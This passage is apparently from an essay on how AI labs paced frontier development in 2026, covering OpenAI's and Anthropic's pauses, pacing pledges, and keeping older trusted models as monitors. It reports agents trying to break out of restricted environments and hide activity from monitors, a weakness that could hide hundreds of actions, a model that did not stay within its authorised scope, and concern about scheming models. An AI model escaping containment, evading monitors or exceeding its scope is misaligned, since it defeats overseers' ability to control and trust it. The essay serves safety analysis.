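While its largest training run was on hold during its summer pause, OpenAI trained and tested smaller models to gather evidence of alignment, and it moved safety and alignment work into its new secure environments first. Other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The new monitoring has continued since the pause and uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it watches. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

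OpenAI used its September pause to work on security. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes how teams of OpenAI's agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's finding that agents had no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors. Here AI labour raised the manageability limit, as Carlsmith hoped, though METR and Redwood Research said in October that they hadn't verified OpenAI's fixes for other weaknesses they had found. One of those weaknesses could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors.

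OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence about willingness, because the company was responding to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) calls it one of the clearest recent examples of a company slowing down because it couldn't trust a model. But a company that withholds a model from customers can still use it for its own research, so cancelling a release does not necessarily slow frontier development.

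Anthropic announced its longer delay on 30 November. It moved the start of pretraining from November to January and said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by then. It also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company said the delay let it move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Anthropic said no incident had prompted the delay, so the delay is better evidence of foresight than OpenAI's pauses.

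Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* fairly objects that only Anthropic's own documents show when training was supposed to begin. The post still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its filing for a stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. In the same filing, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its gains relative to competitors. Meanwhile, the company kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

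The delays are also small compared with the recent acceleration. Even if Anthropic's delay had stopped all of its progress for six weeks, which it surely didn't, at twice the old pace the company would have lost progress that used to take about twelve weeks. By METR's estimate, the acceleration had added nearly a year's worth of progress at the old pace since October 2025.

Rogero's prediction is too strong if it means that companies won't stop for anything, because they stopped several times in 2026 and gave something up each time they did. But each stop lasted days or weeks, the company decided when to end it, and most of the known effort went into security. Security work can extend the time developers spend in the region by making stronger systems manageable. No company stopped advancing its frontier for months to do alignment research with the systems it already had, which the plan may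 require.

### Promises about pace

AI companies have talked about slowing down together more than they have acted on it. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a coordinated voluntary pause with his staff in September. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. Amodei's call did not by itself stop any training, and METR was inside Anthropic measuring the acceleration when he made it.

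Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and has no legal force. Its pledges concern internal controls and outside auditors, so it gave alignment researchers no extra time, though it may help outsiders learn where companies stand. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its employees. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks companies are falling short of that promise, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

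In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposes legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, with an exemption for alignment, security and safety work. The exemption resembles Wehner's idea of giving safety researchers early access, but lasts about half as long as the month in the earlier example. If Anthropic replaced its best model every ten weeks, safety researchers would have the best one to themselves a fifth of the time.

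Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He imagines six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off. Six waits would delay progress by at most twelve weeks, and probably much less, because capabilities researchers can keep using the previous model. If research runs at 2 times the human pace with the new model and 1.6 times with the old one, each wait delays progress by less than three days. On the same assumptions, waits of 60 to 90 days would each delay it by 12 to 18 days. The rule's main benefit may therefore be the head start for safety work, provided Anthropic draws the line between safety and capabilities research honestly.

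OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Before its models passed a set level, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. At the first such level, the test would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. This comes close to making the manageability limit a rule for every company. OpenAI wants common standards because pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it didn't know whether other companies were being as careful. The proposal leaves open how the standards would be enforced.

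It also has the same measurement problem. OpenAI would set the levels using several tests, mainly perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also wouldn't capture gains from new software around a model, like the change that took Astra from 62.7% to 99.9%.

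### Keeping older models at work

A company can keep useful, manageable systems while it trains stronger ones. The time in the region ends when the *strongest* system passes the manageability limit, but older models keep the same abilities. On the invented path with *D* = 0.6*R*, a model at *R* = 70 has *D* = 42, and it remains both useful and manageable after its developer trains another at *R* = 90. It may become easier to manage as people learn how it behaves and improve the safeguards around it.

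Continuing to use older models for alignment research gives developers more time only while somebody keeps any stronger model from doing harm. A developer could lock away the stronger model's weights and hardly run it, but would have to stop anyone from stealing them, and a competitor might run a similar model with fewer precautions. Older models also need computing power that the company could use for newer ones.

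Greenblatt argues that models at the level current when he wrote may stay important, partly because developers may be unable to build much stronger models while remaining confident that they aren't scheming. The best models developers trust may therefore be old ones, which they would want to use to monitor stronger systems they don't trust. They would also need trusted models for some experiments. To test a method for detecting misalignment, for example, researchers can train bad behaviour into one copy of a model and see whether the method can distinguish it from the original. If the original is already misaligned, the experiment can't properly test the method. Greenblatt expects the best trusted models to be much more capable than those he was writing about, but thinks it plausible that they won't be, especially if progress is fast.

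His other reason is computing power. Once AI systems do most of the work of designing and running experiments, the computing power those experiments need may become the main constraint. In his example, an experiment runs a model a million times, while the AI researcher that sets it up takes only a thousand steps. If ten times as much AI labour could find an equally informative version on a model that needs a hundredth of the computing power, the total would fall from 1,001,000 to 20,000, measured in steps by the AI researcher. Half of that would go to labour and half to the experiment. A laboratory could then run fifty such experiments with the computing power that one needed before. Greenblatt warns that small versions won't always preserve the full value of large ones. He thinks that, in the extreme case, most of the value of safety research done before human effort stops mattering could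 come from experiments on models no stronger than those that existed when he wrote.

Both reasons apply mainly to using older models as monitors and experimental subjects. The plan to automate alignment research also needs models that can do the research, and older models' weakness matters more there. An older model can keep doing the engineering and running the kind of scored experiments that Claude Opus 4.8 handled well. Keeping it longer won't give it the research judgement it lacked in the shadow evaluations, though better elicitation or more training might.

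An older model may also not understand a much stronger model's work well enough to notice an error or a deception. A small gap in capability seems manageable, since Claude Sonnet 5 brought an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8 most of the way to the released model's alignment score. Safety methods that the older model develops on weak models may fail on strong ones, which is why Greenblatt favours methods with a principled reason to keep working as models improve.

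Developers could test how far an older, more trusted model can lag behind the newest one and still review its work competently. They would give several generations of models the same new alignment papers, some with serious errors planted by the newest model. If a model two generations old catches nearly all the errors, developers can build more capable models and still have a competent reviewer. If it misses most of them, they would have to delay more capable models or use a newer reviewer they trust less.
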